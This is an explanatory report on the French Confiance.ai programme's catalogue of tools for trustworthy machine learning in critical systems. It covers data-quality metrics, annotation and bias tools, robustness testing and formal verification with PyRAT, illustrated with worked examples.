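# The Confiance.ai catalogue of tools and open-source software for trustworthy AI

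## What Confiance.ai built and how its catalogue is organised

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that ran from January 2021 to September 2024. Its members were industrial companies and research institutes that wanted to use machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from data) in products such as cars, aircraft and factory equipment, where a mistake can injure someone or stop a business. They wrote and collected software tools for designing and checking such products, and wrote guidelines for doing so. The catalogue is the published list of these tools and guidelines. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit created in Brussels in September 2025, now maintains it.

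Thirteen organisations founded the programme. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were research bodies: CEA (the French atomic energy commission), Inria (the national computer science institute), IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which led the programme. An early news report, ActuIA's *The Confiance.ai program reveals its first significant results* (2021), gives the budget as €45 million over four years. Other partners joined later. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) counts 25 industrial and 17 academic partners, including the founders, but elsewhere rounds the total up to "some fifty", the figure most accounts repeat.

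The programme was the technical part of a larger state initiative on securing and certifying AI systems. The initiative's other two parts dealt with standards and the evaluation of applications. The programme aimed to build a software platform on which engineers could design, validate, deploy and maintain critical products containing AI.

### Why a good test score is not enough

A critical system is one whose failure can cause serious harm to people, property or a business. Its machine-learning component is the part that learns from data; the rest is ordinary software and hardware. Engineers usually build the component with three separate sets of labelled examples. They fit the model on a training set, adjust its settings on a validation set, and measure its accuracy on a test set not used in either step. Test accuracy is usually enough evidence for a non-critical system such as a film recommender.

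Average accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall, though. If a component gets all 200 poorly lit photographs wrong in a test set of 10,000 and the rest right, its accuracy is 98%, even though it is useless on the night shift.

The test set also has to resemble the conditions that the system will meet. So many factors can influence a model at once that a valid demonstration might, in the worst case, take millions of test samples, according to *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes restricting the conditions to an operational domain, the range in which the system is meant to work. For a car, this includes the kinds of road, the weather and whether there are pedestrians. Once engineers have written the domain down, they can check that the training and test data cover it.

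Traceability is also difficult. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to the test that checks it. Training breaks that chain because examples replace the written design. Mattioli and colleagues therefore suggest treating the data as detailed requirements, to specify and verify like any others.

Renault, for example, had a vision system that judged the quality of welds on a car chassis very well, but the factory's quality managers still did not trust it (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022, *The wall of safety for AI*, CEUR Workshop Proceedings, vol. 3087). The programme set out to build arguments that would persuade them. Another of its papers, *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, calls the goal "justified trust".

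The programme broke trustworthiness down into trust attributes, properties that engineers can assess one at a time. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when the input is disturbed, for instance by blur. Explainability is how well a person can understand why a model gave a particular answer. Braunschweig and colleagues admit that in the early phases, "trustworthy" could in practice be read as "safe".

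### The engineering environment

The engineering environment was the platform meant to let partners use the programme's tools together. Seven projects contributed to it. The programme's slides, *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021), show one block for the environment with its tools and use cases, and six for research: methods and metrics, certification, data and knowledge engineering, trustworthy design, verification and validation, and embedded systems (computers built into a product, with tight limits on memory and power).

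The first version came out in late 2021 with just over 20 components, some software and some methods, alongside an MLOps chain, a set of programs that automatically processes data, trains models and deploys them. Industrial partners could install it from spring 2022, and ActuIA collected their reactions that October. Safran had installed the whole environment on one of its own servers because its work was too sensitive for a public cloud. Sopra Steria was more interested in using individual tools in its own systems. A second version, due at the end of 2022, grouped tools into four platforms: data, robustness and monitoring, explainability, and embedding.

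It is harder to establish how well the tools worked together. Safran's chief AI engineer told ActuIA that the company still planned to check whether the MLOps tools would work with the explainability and robustness tools. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois, 2024) still described the environment as under construction, with its functional specification and architecture yet to be modelled. Neither source explains how the programme packaged individual tools or which data formats they exchanged. The European Trustworthy AI Association has documented a later platform in more detail, though its design is not evidence of how the 2021 version worked. The later platform runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines, and installs applications from ready-made packages called Helm charts.

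### The end-to-end method

In early 2024, the best-documented link between the tools was the end-to-end method, the programme's written procedure for designing, evaluating and operating a machine-learning component. It specifies where to use each tool.

Awadid and colleagues built it by taking the overall order of steps from draft international standards for AI engineering and the detail from the programme's research teams. The order follows the "V cycle" used in systems engineering, in which engineers specify the whole system, then the component, then the model and its data, and afterwards test these levels in reverse order.

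The method is a set of nested diagrams. An engineer who opens the step "evaluate the trained model" finds a diagram for each trust attribute. The one for robustness has two phases. In the first, testing, the engineer disturbs the test data and measures how far the model departs from its normal behaviour. The second, formal verification, is a mathematical proof about the model's internal structure. Proof takes a lot of resources, so the programme recommends attempting it only after the tests have gone well. Tools are attached to the lowest-level diagrams.

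The choice among them depends on the case. In *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues list the criteria for a robustness test: the type of model, the type of data, the kind and strength of disturbance, and the level of robustness required. The paper describes the Body of Knowledge, the website that publishes the method. They warn that following the method does not guarantee compliance with regulation, although it may help a company justify a claim of compliance.

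The method as a whole had been tested less than its individual parts. When Awadid and colleagues wrote, some engineering steps were not yet covered. Researchers had tried each technique alone on a use case, but had not yet run several in succession on the same use case. According to CEA-List, Renault's weld inspection became the method's first end-to-end evaluation.

### The nine functional sets

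The founders presented the catalogue publicly on 7 March 2024, with its software divided into nine functional sets. IRT SystemX's announcement, *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), names the sets but does not define them, so the inputs and outputs below are inferred from the programme's technical papers.

| Functional set | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end engineering | System requirements and intended conditions of use | An ordered set of engineering activities, with roles and expected results |
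| Data lifecycle | Raw data and the operational domain | Cleaned and labelled training, validation and test sets |
| Model and component lifecycle | Datasets and model requirements | Trained models and the components built around them |
| Component evaluation | A trained model, test data and required levels of performance | Measurements to compare with the requirements |
| Deployment | An evaluated component and the limits of the target hardware | A version that runs inside the larger system |
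| Operation | Live data from the system in service | Alerts, and new data for maintenance or retraining |
| Robustness | A model and a specified disturbance | The loss of performance as the disturbance grows, or a proof that the model tolerates it |
| Explainability | A model and one of its decisions | The parts of the input that most influenced the decision |
| Uncertainty | A model's predictions and examples with known answers | A range or set of plausible answers at a stated confidence level |

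The announcement's English name for the sixth set, "operating system management", presumably refers to managing a system in operation, not a computer's operating system.

The sets overlap. The first six follow the life of a component, while the last three cover subjects that come up at several stages of it, so a robustness test belongs under both robustness and evaluation. *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025), a talk by the programme's former president, includes a slide on the functional sets with nine figures that add up to 266. Mangeant reports roughly 180 tools and guidelines overall, so if each figure is the number of items in one set, many items must belong to more than one.

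### One component, followed through the sets

For example, a team building a component that classifies photographs of welds as "sound" or "defective" would begin with end-to-end engineering. The team would specify that the component must detect missing and broken welds, and would limit the operational domain to one camera model, two types of chassis, and brightness between two measured levels.

That description goes to the people handling data. They collect photographs from the production line, have inspectors label them, and compare the collection with the operational domain. Almost none of the photographs of defective welds were taken near the lower brightness limit, so the team gathers more of these before training. Tools such as DQM-ML, DebiAI and Pixano do this sort of work. The team then uses the model lifecycle tools to train several versions of the model and record which data went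 into each.

Evaluation begins with accuracy and then draws on the three subject sets. For robustness, an engineer adds blur and dead pixels to the test photographs and plots the errors against the strength of the disturbance. The plot means little until somebody from the factory says how much blur a real camera produces, as Braunschweig and colleagues point out about the real Renault case. An explainability tool then highlights the areas of the photograph that drove each decision. If it highlights a clamp beside the weld, the model has learned a shortcut and the team has to go back to the data. An uncertainty tool lets the component return both answers when it cannot separate them, and an operator then looks at the weld.

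The component is then deployed on a small computer beside the line, which has to return a result before the next chassis arrives. If engineers compress the model to make it faster, they need to repeat at least some of the evaluation because the model has changed. Once the component is in operation, a monitor compares incoming photographs with the operational domain. When a lamp fails and the brightness drops below the limit, the monitor raises an alert, the operator takes over, and the new photographs go back to the data team.

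The operational domain written at the start determines which data to collect, which disturbances are worth testing and when the monitor should raise an alert, so a vague description weakens every later step.

### Counting the tools and guidelines

The catalogue contains software and written guidelines. Some tools, such as DQM-ML, were developed in the programme. Partners brought in others that already existed. CEA developed Pixano, and IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* page lists the explainability library Xplique and the uncertainty library PUNCC as products of DEEL, a separate research project. The guidelines explain how to carry out an activity, with or without a particular tool.

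Published totals vary with the date. In October 2022 ActuIA reported more than 100 software components in design, at different levels of maturity. By March 2024 CEA-List counted more than 60 that were "evaluated and accessible", about half of which (30) were developed within the programme. In November 2025 the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reported 50 engineering tools and more than 130 methodological guidelines, so most items in the catalogue are documents. Mangeant's figures from the same month agree. None of these sources explains the drop from more than 60 to 50. The association may have left some tools out or may count them differently, so the 2024 proportion developed within the programme may not hold for the current list.

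The March 2024 announcement made the end-to-end method and the open-source components accessible to outside researchers and companies through the Body of Knowledge website. It did not state how many of the 60 components were open source, and "accessible" may include software available on other terms.

### What the programme left out

The programme's closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), published under the direction of Michel Morvan, places generative AI outside the programme's scope but adds that some results carry over, such as work on generating images and one use case on language. Partners did use generative models as tools. Air Liquide, for example, turned night photographs into daytime ones so that its bottle-counting system could read them. But the programme did not deliver a method designed for putting a chatbot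 into a critical system.

The scope also ended up narrower than the founders had planned. Under their roadmap, the programme would move from data-driven AI in low-criticality uses to hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit knowledge, in highly critical uses by 2024. Awadid and colleagues limited their method to machine learning because that was what industry mostly wanted to integrate. In March 2024, the partners still listed hybrid AI, generative AI and the cybersecurity of critical systems as subjects for new projects.

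## Tools for checking and annotating data

Three open-source tools from the catalogue's data lifecycle set help engineers check and label data. DQM-ML calculates scores for a dataset. DebiAI displays the data in charts so that people can look for problems. Pixano lets users label images and correct the labels. IRT SystemX developed DebiAI, and built DQM-ML with Atos and CEA, according to IRT SystemX's *DQM* (2025). Pixano comes from CEA List, CEA's digital technology institute.

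### What goes into DQM-ML and what comes out

DQM-ML works mostly on tables. For a set of photographs, the table has one row per photograph and columns such as weather, time of day or brightness. The user writes a short configuration file that lists the table to read, the columns to examine and the metrics to calculate. A single command then calculates all the metrics and writes the results to a file.

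IRT SystemX's *Guideline* describes version 1 of the program, which reads CSV, Excel and Parquet files, or joins all the files in a folder into one table. Some metrics compare the data with a target, so the user also has to specify the distribution the data should follow and the number of bins (ranges) for sorting the values. The results file contains both the configuration and the scores, so a colleague can later see which settings produced each score.

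Completeness is the simplest score:

completeness = filled cells ÷ all cells

In IRT SystemX's sample results, four columns score 1, 0.782, 0.48 and 0.211, and the overall score is their average, 0.618. Nearly four-fifths of the cells in the last column are empty. A cell counts as filled even if its value is wrong.

IRT SystemX's *Welcome to dqm-ml's documentation* lists the metrics under two headings, one for those that depend on the data alone and one for those that also depend on a model. Completeness, representativeness and diversity need only the data, so a team can calculate them before training a model. The domain gap also requires a neural network, because it compares two sets of images after the network has processed them.

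### Metrics of the data alone

Representativeness is how closely a column's distribution matches a specification, which should come from the operational domain. In DQM-ML, the target distribution can be either uniform, where all values are equally common, or normal (a bell curve).

The chi-square test sorts the values into bins and compares the number observed in each bin, O, with the number expected, E:

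χ² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E

The sum runs over all the bins, and a larger total means a worse fit. Even well-chosen data will differ slightly from the target by chance, so the test converts χ² into a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the data came from the target. The conversion depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of bins minus one. DQM-ML labels a column as not following the distribution when the p-value is below 5%.

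The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. Write Fₙ(x) for the share of the data at or below a value x, and F(x) for the share that the target predicts. The test statistic is the widest gap between them:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

If 60% of the photographs have a brightness of 100 or less and the target predicts 45%, D is at least 0.15. D also converts to a p-value. Version 2 of DQM-ML, a rewrite released in 2026, runs the test on a random sample of at most 500 values from each batch of data.

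The Gini-Simpson index measures diversity. If p is the share of the data in each category, then:

G = 1 − Σ p²

This is the chance that two images drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. It is zero when all images are in the same category. With k categories, it reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/k when each has the same number of images.

The index doesn't compare the dataset with a target, although IRT SystemX defines diversity as the presence of everything the specification requires. If the specification requires snow and the dataset has none, the index is calculated over the other kinds of weather. The wider field has no settled definition of diversity either. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) cites a taxonomy with five definitions, and other work in which existing measures fail in simple cases. Version 2 leaves out the diversity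 metrics for now, including relative diversity, which the programme devised itself. DQM-ML's *Roadmap & Limitations* gives the reason as "pending scientific discussion".

The programme also devised GRTE, short for Granular and Relative Theoretical Entropy. It uses Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when all the data fall in one bin and highest when they fill the bins evenly. The source code of DQM-ML (2026) defines GRTE as:

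GRTE = exp(−2 × |H of the target − H of the data|)

The score is 1 when the two entropies are equal and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows. By default, scores above 0.5 are labelled "high representativeness".

Entropy doesn't depend on which bin holds which share. If the target were 70% dry and 30% wet, and the data were 30% dry and 70% wet, the entropies would be identical and GRTE would be a perfect 1. DQM-ML normally avoids this by choosing bins so that the target puts an equal share in each, but the problem can arise when the formula is applied to an uneven target.

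### A worked example

Suppose a team wants 100 road images, 25 for each of four weather conditions, but finds 40 in clear weather, 30 in rain, 20 in fog and 10 in snow.

χ² = (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) ÷ 25 = 500 ÷ 25 = 20

Four conditions give 3 degrees of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 7.81, and the result is far above it. If sampling were even across the conditions, a mismatch this large would occur only about once in 6,000 attempts, so the team can rule out chance.

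The Gini-Simpson index looks much more reassuring:

G = 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70

The maximum for four conditions is 0.75. GRTE comes to 0.81, which DQM-ML would label as high.

The scores differ because they answer different questions. Chi-square measures how strong the evidence of a mismatch is, and evidence accumulates with more images. The other two measure how uneven the proportions are, whatever the number of images. Keeping the proportions fixed and changing the size of the dataset makes this clear:

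| Images (clear, rain, fog, snow) | Chi-square (threshold 7.81) | Gini-Simpson (maximum 0.75) | GRTE (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (8, 6, 4, 2) | 4 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 100 (40, 30, 20, 10) | 20 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 (400, 300, 200, 100) | 200 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The smallest dataset passes the chi-square test with only two images of snow, while the largest has a hundred and fails badly. A team that relied only on the test result would prefer the worse dataset.

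The same disagreement appears in IRT SystemX's sample results. Three columns have chi-square scores, evidently p-values, below 10⁻³³, so they clearly do not follow the requested normal distribution. Yet their GRTE scores are 0.84, 0.76 and 0.70, all "high" under version 2's default. A team also needs to look at the counts and decide whether ten images of snow are enough for what the car has to do.

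### Why the target matters more than the score

Suppose the team then collects more images and ends up with exactly 25 of each condition. Chi-square falls to 0, and Gini-Simpson and GRTE reach their maximums. But the car will drive in a region where the weather is clear 40% of the time, rainy 30%, foggy 20% and snowy 10%. Against that target, the balanced dataset has a chi-square of 30.2 and fails, while the original dataset has a chi-square of 0.

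DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a comparable toolkit, calls a dataset representative when its conditions and their frequencies match those the model will meet after deployment. By that definition, the even dataset isn't representative, but a team may still have good reason to want it. For example, a team that needs to know how the car behaves in snow needs plenty of snow to test on. The choice depends on the purpose of the dataset and can't be made from metrics alone. If the team forgot that the region also has sandstorms, every score above could be perfect even though the dataset lacked weather the car would meet.

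Users of DQM-ML can easily make one version of this mistake by asking for a normal distribution without giving its mean and spread. The program then estimates both from the data it is checking, so it tests only whether the values form a bell curve. A set of photographs that are all far too dark can pass, because the program compares their brightness with a curve centred on their own average. Estimating the mean and spread this way also makes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test too lenient, since the curve has already been fitted to the same data.

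### The domain gap

A model trained on one kind of image often does worse on another, for example when a factory replaces its cameras or when engineers train the model on computer-generated images and then use it on real ones. Domain gap metrics are meant to measure the difference between the two kinds of image before it causes errors.

DQM-ML uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings. The program then compares the embeddings of a source dataset, such as the training images, with those of a target dataset, such as images from a new camera.

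One of its measures is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In general form, with x and x′ drawn from the source, y and y′ from the target, and k a function that scores how similar two embeddings are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The value is large when images resemble others in their own dataset more than those in the other one. DQM-ML's *dqm_ml_pytorch.domain_gap* uses the simplest choice of k, the dot product, which reduces the formula to the squared distance between the two average embeddings:

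MMD² = ‖μ of the source − μ of the target‖²

If embeddings had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 2) and (4, 6), the result would be 3² + 4² = 25. This number has no meaning on its own because its scale depends on the network. An engineer could interpret it by comparing it with the result for two random halves of the source images.

This version of MMD is quick to compute but compares only average embeddings. A dataset of very dark and very bright photographs could have the same average embedding as one of only moderately lit photographs, in which case the MMD would be zero. Another measure in the library, the Fréchet inception distance, also compares how the embeddings vary around their averages.

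The measured gap also depends on the network that produces the embeddings. IRT SystemX's example takes them from ResNet-18, a widely used general-purpose image network. A component built on a different network may be sensitive to differences that ResNet-18 does not capture, so a small gap is weak evidence that the component will handle them.

### Problems in the version 2 code

The formulas above are standard apart from GRTE, but the program does not always follow them. In the DQM-ML source code of April 2026, the chi-square test gets its expected counts by drawing random values from the target distribution and counting them, rather than using exact counts such as 25, 25, 25 and 25. Comments in the code indicate that version 1 did the same. The draw adds about as much chance variation as the data contain. With the default ten bins, standard theory implies that a column that truly matches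 a fully specified target would fail about half the time, rather than the stated 5%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the program draws as many random values as there are data points.

The Shannon entropy score is also flawed, because the program calculates it from the target alone. With ten evenly filled bins, the program reports "high diversity" for practically any dataset, and with four it reports "low diversity".

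The code for the Wasserstein distance, another domain-gap measure, also contains a mistake. By default, it should average over up to 64 numbers in each embedding, but a loop overwrites its own data after the first number, so the result reflects only one. Later releases may have corrected these faults. Until a team has checked, it would be safer to compute the chi-square test separately.

### What the 2024 paper adds

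*DQM* (Chaouche, Randon and colleagues, 2024) introduced the library and its division into data-only and model-dependent metrics. The abstract reports that the programme used the library to evaluate datasets for industrial purposes such as autonomous driving, but gives no scores. IRT SystemX's 2025 announcement of the library says that experiments showed its effectiveness, also without giving figures.

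Neither the abstract nor the announcement reports an experiment in which engineers trained models on datasets with better and worse DQM-ML scores and then compared the models on new data. Such an experiment would be the most useful evidence of how well the scores predict a model's performance. Until that is shown, the scores are best treated as descriptions of a dataset.

DQM-ML's listed metrics also cover only part of data quality. The European standards body ETSI published *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* in May 2026. Its 18 metrics include accuracy, consistency, freedom from duplicates, fairness and privacy, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. None of the metrics DQM-ML lists checks whether a label is correct, so someone has to look at the images to find out.

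### DebiAI: finding bias and comparing models

DebiAI is a web application for exploring a dataset through charts. Each sample can include its input data, the correct answer, its context (such as the camera used and the weather) and the answers of one or more models. Users can load all this from a Python program or set up a "data provider", a small web service that lets DebiAI read the data without making a second copy. Mansion, Braud and colleagues explain in *DebiAI* (2024) that the data model is generic, so the same tool handles classification, regression and object detection.

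IRT SystemX's *Bias detection and contextual evaluation tool for your AI projects* describes DebiAI as a set of graphical tools with which users look for bias and outliers themselves. "Bias" here means any imbalance in the data that could mislead a model, whether or not it is unfair to anyone.

Charts can reveal problems that DQM-ML's scores miss, because most of those scores treat one column at a time. Suppose a dataset has 100 road images, 50 of rain by day and 50 of dry roads at night. The weather and time-of-day columns are each evenly split, so both would get top scores, but there are no images of rain at night. A chart of weather against time of day would make that gap obvious.

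DebiAI also breaks down model results by context, so engineers can compare models in each context before choosing one. Suppose a team tests two models for a car on 900 daytime and 100 night-time images. Model A gets 873 of the daytime images and 70 of the night-time images right, for an overall accuracy of 94.3%. Model B gets 846 and 88 right, for 93.4%. Model A is more accurate overall, but it fails on 30% of the night-time images, compared with 12% for Model B. If the car has to drive at night, the team may well prefer Model B.

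The user can also select samples from a chart and save them, for instance to retrain a model on them or have them relabelled. The programme did this with WoodScape, a set of labelled images that Valeo took with four fisheye cameras. IRT SystemX reports that DebiAI helped detect biases and annotation errors, and that the team then exported the errors to the project's annotation tool. It does not say how many errors were found or whether correcting them improved a model. IRT SystemX also tested DebiAI on use cases from Thales and Safran. *Optimizing data profiling in artificial intelligence projects* (2025) gives no figures for these tests either.

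### Pixano: labelling images and video

Pixano is a tool for marking objects in images. A model that detects pedestrians, for example, needs thousands of images in which someone has marked the pedestrians. CEA List names several kinds of annotation that Pixano supports. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, quick to draw but loose. A polygon follows the outline more closely, and a pixel mask assigns each pixel to an object or to the background. Pixano's feature list also includes three-dimensional boxes for point clouds, which are sets of points measured by a laser scanner.

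Pixano is useful largely because it reduces manual work. In a video, the annotator marks an object in a few keyframes and Pixano fills in the frames between them. For still images, it can use Segment Anything, a model from Meta that outlines objects automatically. The annotator still has to check the result, because a model trained on outlines that mistakenly include shadows will learn to include them too.

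Pixano also helps users find the images worth labelling. CEA List's *Data-driven AI for computer vision made easier with Pixano* describes dataset statistics, such as how noisy the images are, and a search engine that retrieves images from a written description. An annotator who needs more snow scenes could search for "road covered in snow" even if nobody has labelled the images by weather.

CEA List rewrote Pixano in Python, and the new version may not yet have every feature in earlier descriptions. The page for version 0.8.0, released in September 2026, lists text, images and video as supported and point clouds as coming "soon", so teams that work with laser scanners should check for point cloud support before adopting it. According to CEA List's *Pixano*, the programming interface may also still change.

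### Using the three tools together

The programme treated DebiAI and Pixano as a pair. IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* explains that engineers use them to identify data of interest and then view, correct or annotate it. In the same document, Antoine Leblanc, a manufacturing expert at Renault, says both tools are useful because they are accessible and fit into different working environments. DQM-ML can run alone or inside DebiAI.

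For the road images, a team might begin by labelling a first batch in Pixano and recording the weather and time of day for each image. DQM-ML then checks the table, starting with completeness, because IRT SystemX warns that DebiAI's Python module does not accept empty values. The team has to fill or remove them before loading the data into DebiAI. It also has to code the weather as numbers from 1 to 4 for the representativeness scores, because version 2 of DQM-ML discards text when calculating them.

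The scores show that snow is scarce. In DebiAI, the team finds that the few snow images all come from one camera and that a trial model misses most of the pedestrians in them. The team selects those images, opens them in Pixano, and sees that the annotators overlooked people in white coats. The annotators correct the labels, and the team collects more snow images from the other cameras and runs DQM-ML again on the larger set.

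Moving data around this loop probably takes some programming. DQM-ML reads tables, while Pixano imports and exports image-labelling formats such as COCO, so someone has to write a script that converts between them and preserves each image's identifier. WoodScape shows that the step from DebiAI to an annotation tool works on a real project, although IRT SystemX does not name the tool.

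## Tools for testing robustness, explaining decisions and measuring uncertainty

A model trained on good data can still perform poorly, so after training, a team has to find out how blurred photographs or noisy sensors affect its outputs, what those outputs depend on, and how far wrong they are likely to be.

Confiance.ai developed only some of the tools for this work. CEA-List says in *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* that it developed AIMOS, which tests robustness, within the programme. CEA started PyRAT, which proves properties of neural networks, in 2019 and later used it on the programme's industrial cases, as Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024). MAPIE, a library that puts error margins on predictions, received funding from Confiance.ai and the Île-de-France region. Saimple belongs to the company Numalis. The catalogue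 lists it, according to the OECD's *SAIMPLE*, an entry in a public directory of AI tools.

### Testing with disturbed inputs

A robustness test needs a requirement that limits how much the model's behaviour may change under a disturbance of a given strength. Awadid and Robert set out the programme's procedure in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. Suppose a model classifies 96% of clean photographs correctly, and the requirement allows a drop of two percentage points under a certain amount of blur. The engineer blurs the test photographs and runs the model again. If accuracy is now 95%, the model passes. If it is 93.5%, the model narrowly fails, so the engineer reduces the blur until the drop is within two points and reports that amount of blur. If it is 70%, the engineer stops, because further tests are not worth the time. The procedure does not say where a slight failure becomes a serious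 one, so a team should set that threshold before it sees the results.

AIMOS applies disturbances, many of which imitate the effects of physical faults, such as motion blur from a vibrating camera, missing lines of pixels from a failing sensor, and Gaussian noise from electrical interference. Random disturbances can miss a model's worst case, but another component from the programme runs adversarial attacks, which calculate small changes to the input that make the model fail.

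AIMOS also does metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. Airbus supplied a case based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. If another aircraft approaches from the mirror-image angle, the neural network should give the mirror-image instruction. Engineers can check this without knowing the correct instruction for either approach.

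CEA-List tested 45 networks this way and found that 42 were more than 95% stable, while the other three were only 60% to 70% stable. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a CEA platform that runs several verification tools, breaks down what appears to be the same test by instruction. On average, the answers were consistent for 99.8% of "right" instructions but only 89.7% of "clear of conflict" ones, which mean that no manoeuvre is needed. A team would want both sets of results to identify weak networks as well as weak instructions. The test measures only consistency, so a network that steered towards the other aircraft from both sides would pass.

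These are early results, and few others are public. CEA-List also used AIMOS to rank Renault's weld-inspection models by how stable they were when images were blurred, but Awadid and Robert withhold the detailed results of the programme's industrial tests for confidentiality.

### Proving a result for every input in a range

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range. Take a toy model with two inputs:

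score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2

ReLU, a function found in many neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose a positive score means "sound" and a negative one means "defective". At the input (1.0, 0.4), the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the answer is "sound".

If each input can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and at most 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the score stays between 0.2 and 0.6. This proves that the score is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

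If each input can change by up to 0.3, x₁ can fall to 0.7 while x₂ rises to 0.7. The difference is then zero and the score is −0.2, so the answer flips. The input (0.7, 0.7) is a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect. The score keeps its sign as long as each input changes by less than 0.2.

Random testing could easily miss this failure. If both inputs vary evenly over the wider range, about one combination in 18 gives a negative score, so a set of ten random tests would miss the failure more than half the time. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and the combinations that cause a failure can be far rarer.

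This kind of proof, called local robustness, shows that the answer stays the same under small changes to one input, but not that the answer was right. The range also allows each pixel to change separately by a small amount, which poorly describes rain or a dirty lens.

Engineers can prove more useful properties when the inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, one such property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Lemesle and colleagues also describe a hybrid system built by Airbus that uses its neural network only where PyRAT has verified it.

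### Why the bounds become loose or costly

The toy proof used intervals, which record only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. They don't record whether two quantities depend on the same input.

Suppose the next layer of the toy network takes h = x₁ − x₂ and calculates x₁ − h. The result is x₂, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, a range three times as wide as the true one. The next layer starts from this wider range and may widen it further. In a deep network, the final range can include both positive and negative values, and the proof then fails even if the network is stable.

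PyRAT can use zonotopes, which keep track of shared inputs. It writes each quantity as a centre plus some sources of variation, each between −1 and 1:

x₁ = 1.0 + 0.1e₁

x₂ = 0.4 + 0.1e₂

h = 0.6 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

x₁ − h = 0.4 + 0.1e₂

The e₁ terms cancel, which leaves exactly 0.3 to 0.5.

This works for addition and for multiplication by constants, but ReLU has a bend at zero. When a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, PyRAT replaces the bend with a sloping band that contains it, and adds a new source of variation for the band's width. Each band loosens the bounds a little, and the added source slows every later calculation. PyRAT can merge sources to save time, but this loosens the bounds further.

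The other remedy is for PyRAT to treat the negative and positive cases of a neuron separately. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so it needs no band. But each split can double the number of cases, and 20 neurons can produce over a million. PyRAT starts with the neurons it estimates have the most influence, and drops each case once the property is proved for it. With unlimited time, this would prove or disprove any property of a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. In practice, users set a time limit, and the answer may be "unknown" or "timeout" instead of true or false.

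### What PyRAT has proved

In 2022 Mattioli and colleagues described formal verification as still at an early stage of research. Experiments that Lemesle and colleagues published in 2024 show what had since become possible and how much the results depend on the number of inputs. The table gives the best result for each task.

| Task | Inputs to the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
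|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting failed mooring lines on offshore platforms (4 properties) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (186 properties) | 5 | 138 | 47 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, small colour photographs (100 images) | 3,072 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

The photograph network had 2.5 million parameters, and PyRAT had 100 seconds for each image. Using plain zonotopes, PyRAT proved none of the 100 images stable. With a more precise version that added constraints, it proved 8 stable, and splitting neurons raised that to 32.

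The result from Confiance.ai looks far better. In a March 2024 benchmark, PyRAT proved that models were robust to small disturbances on more than 90% of a test set of 224-by-224-pixel photographs. The difference is that the programme had trained the models with a technique that makes them easier to verify, and they still reached 95% accuracy. So a company that wants a proof at this size probably has to plan for it before training. The benchmark is weak evidence that PyRAT could verify an ordinary network already in use. Lemesle and colleagues also do not say how small the disturbances were.

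PyRAT's proofs also do not always account for the rounding errors in computer arithmetic. PyRAT can allow for these errors only when it runs on an ordinary processor, but large networks need a graphics processor. The CIFAR-100 experiments ran on a graphics processor, so those proofs are valid only if rounding errors did not affect the results.

PyRAT came third in the international verification competition in 2023 and second in 2024. It ran out of time on about 500 more cases than the winner, α,β-CROWN, and fell behind mainly on networks with many inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that CEA entered PyRAT for every benchmark in 2025, when it was still closed source. Researchers and teachers can get a free academic licence. Saimple uses the same general technique, abstract interpretation, but its OECD entry gives no test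 results.

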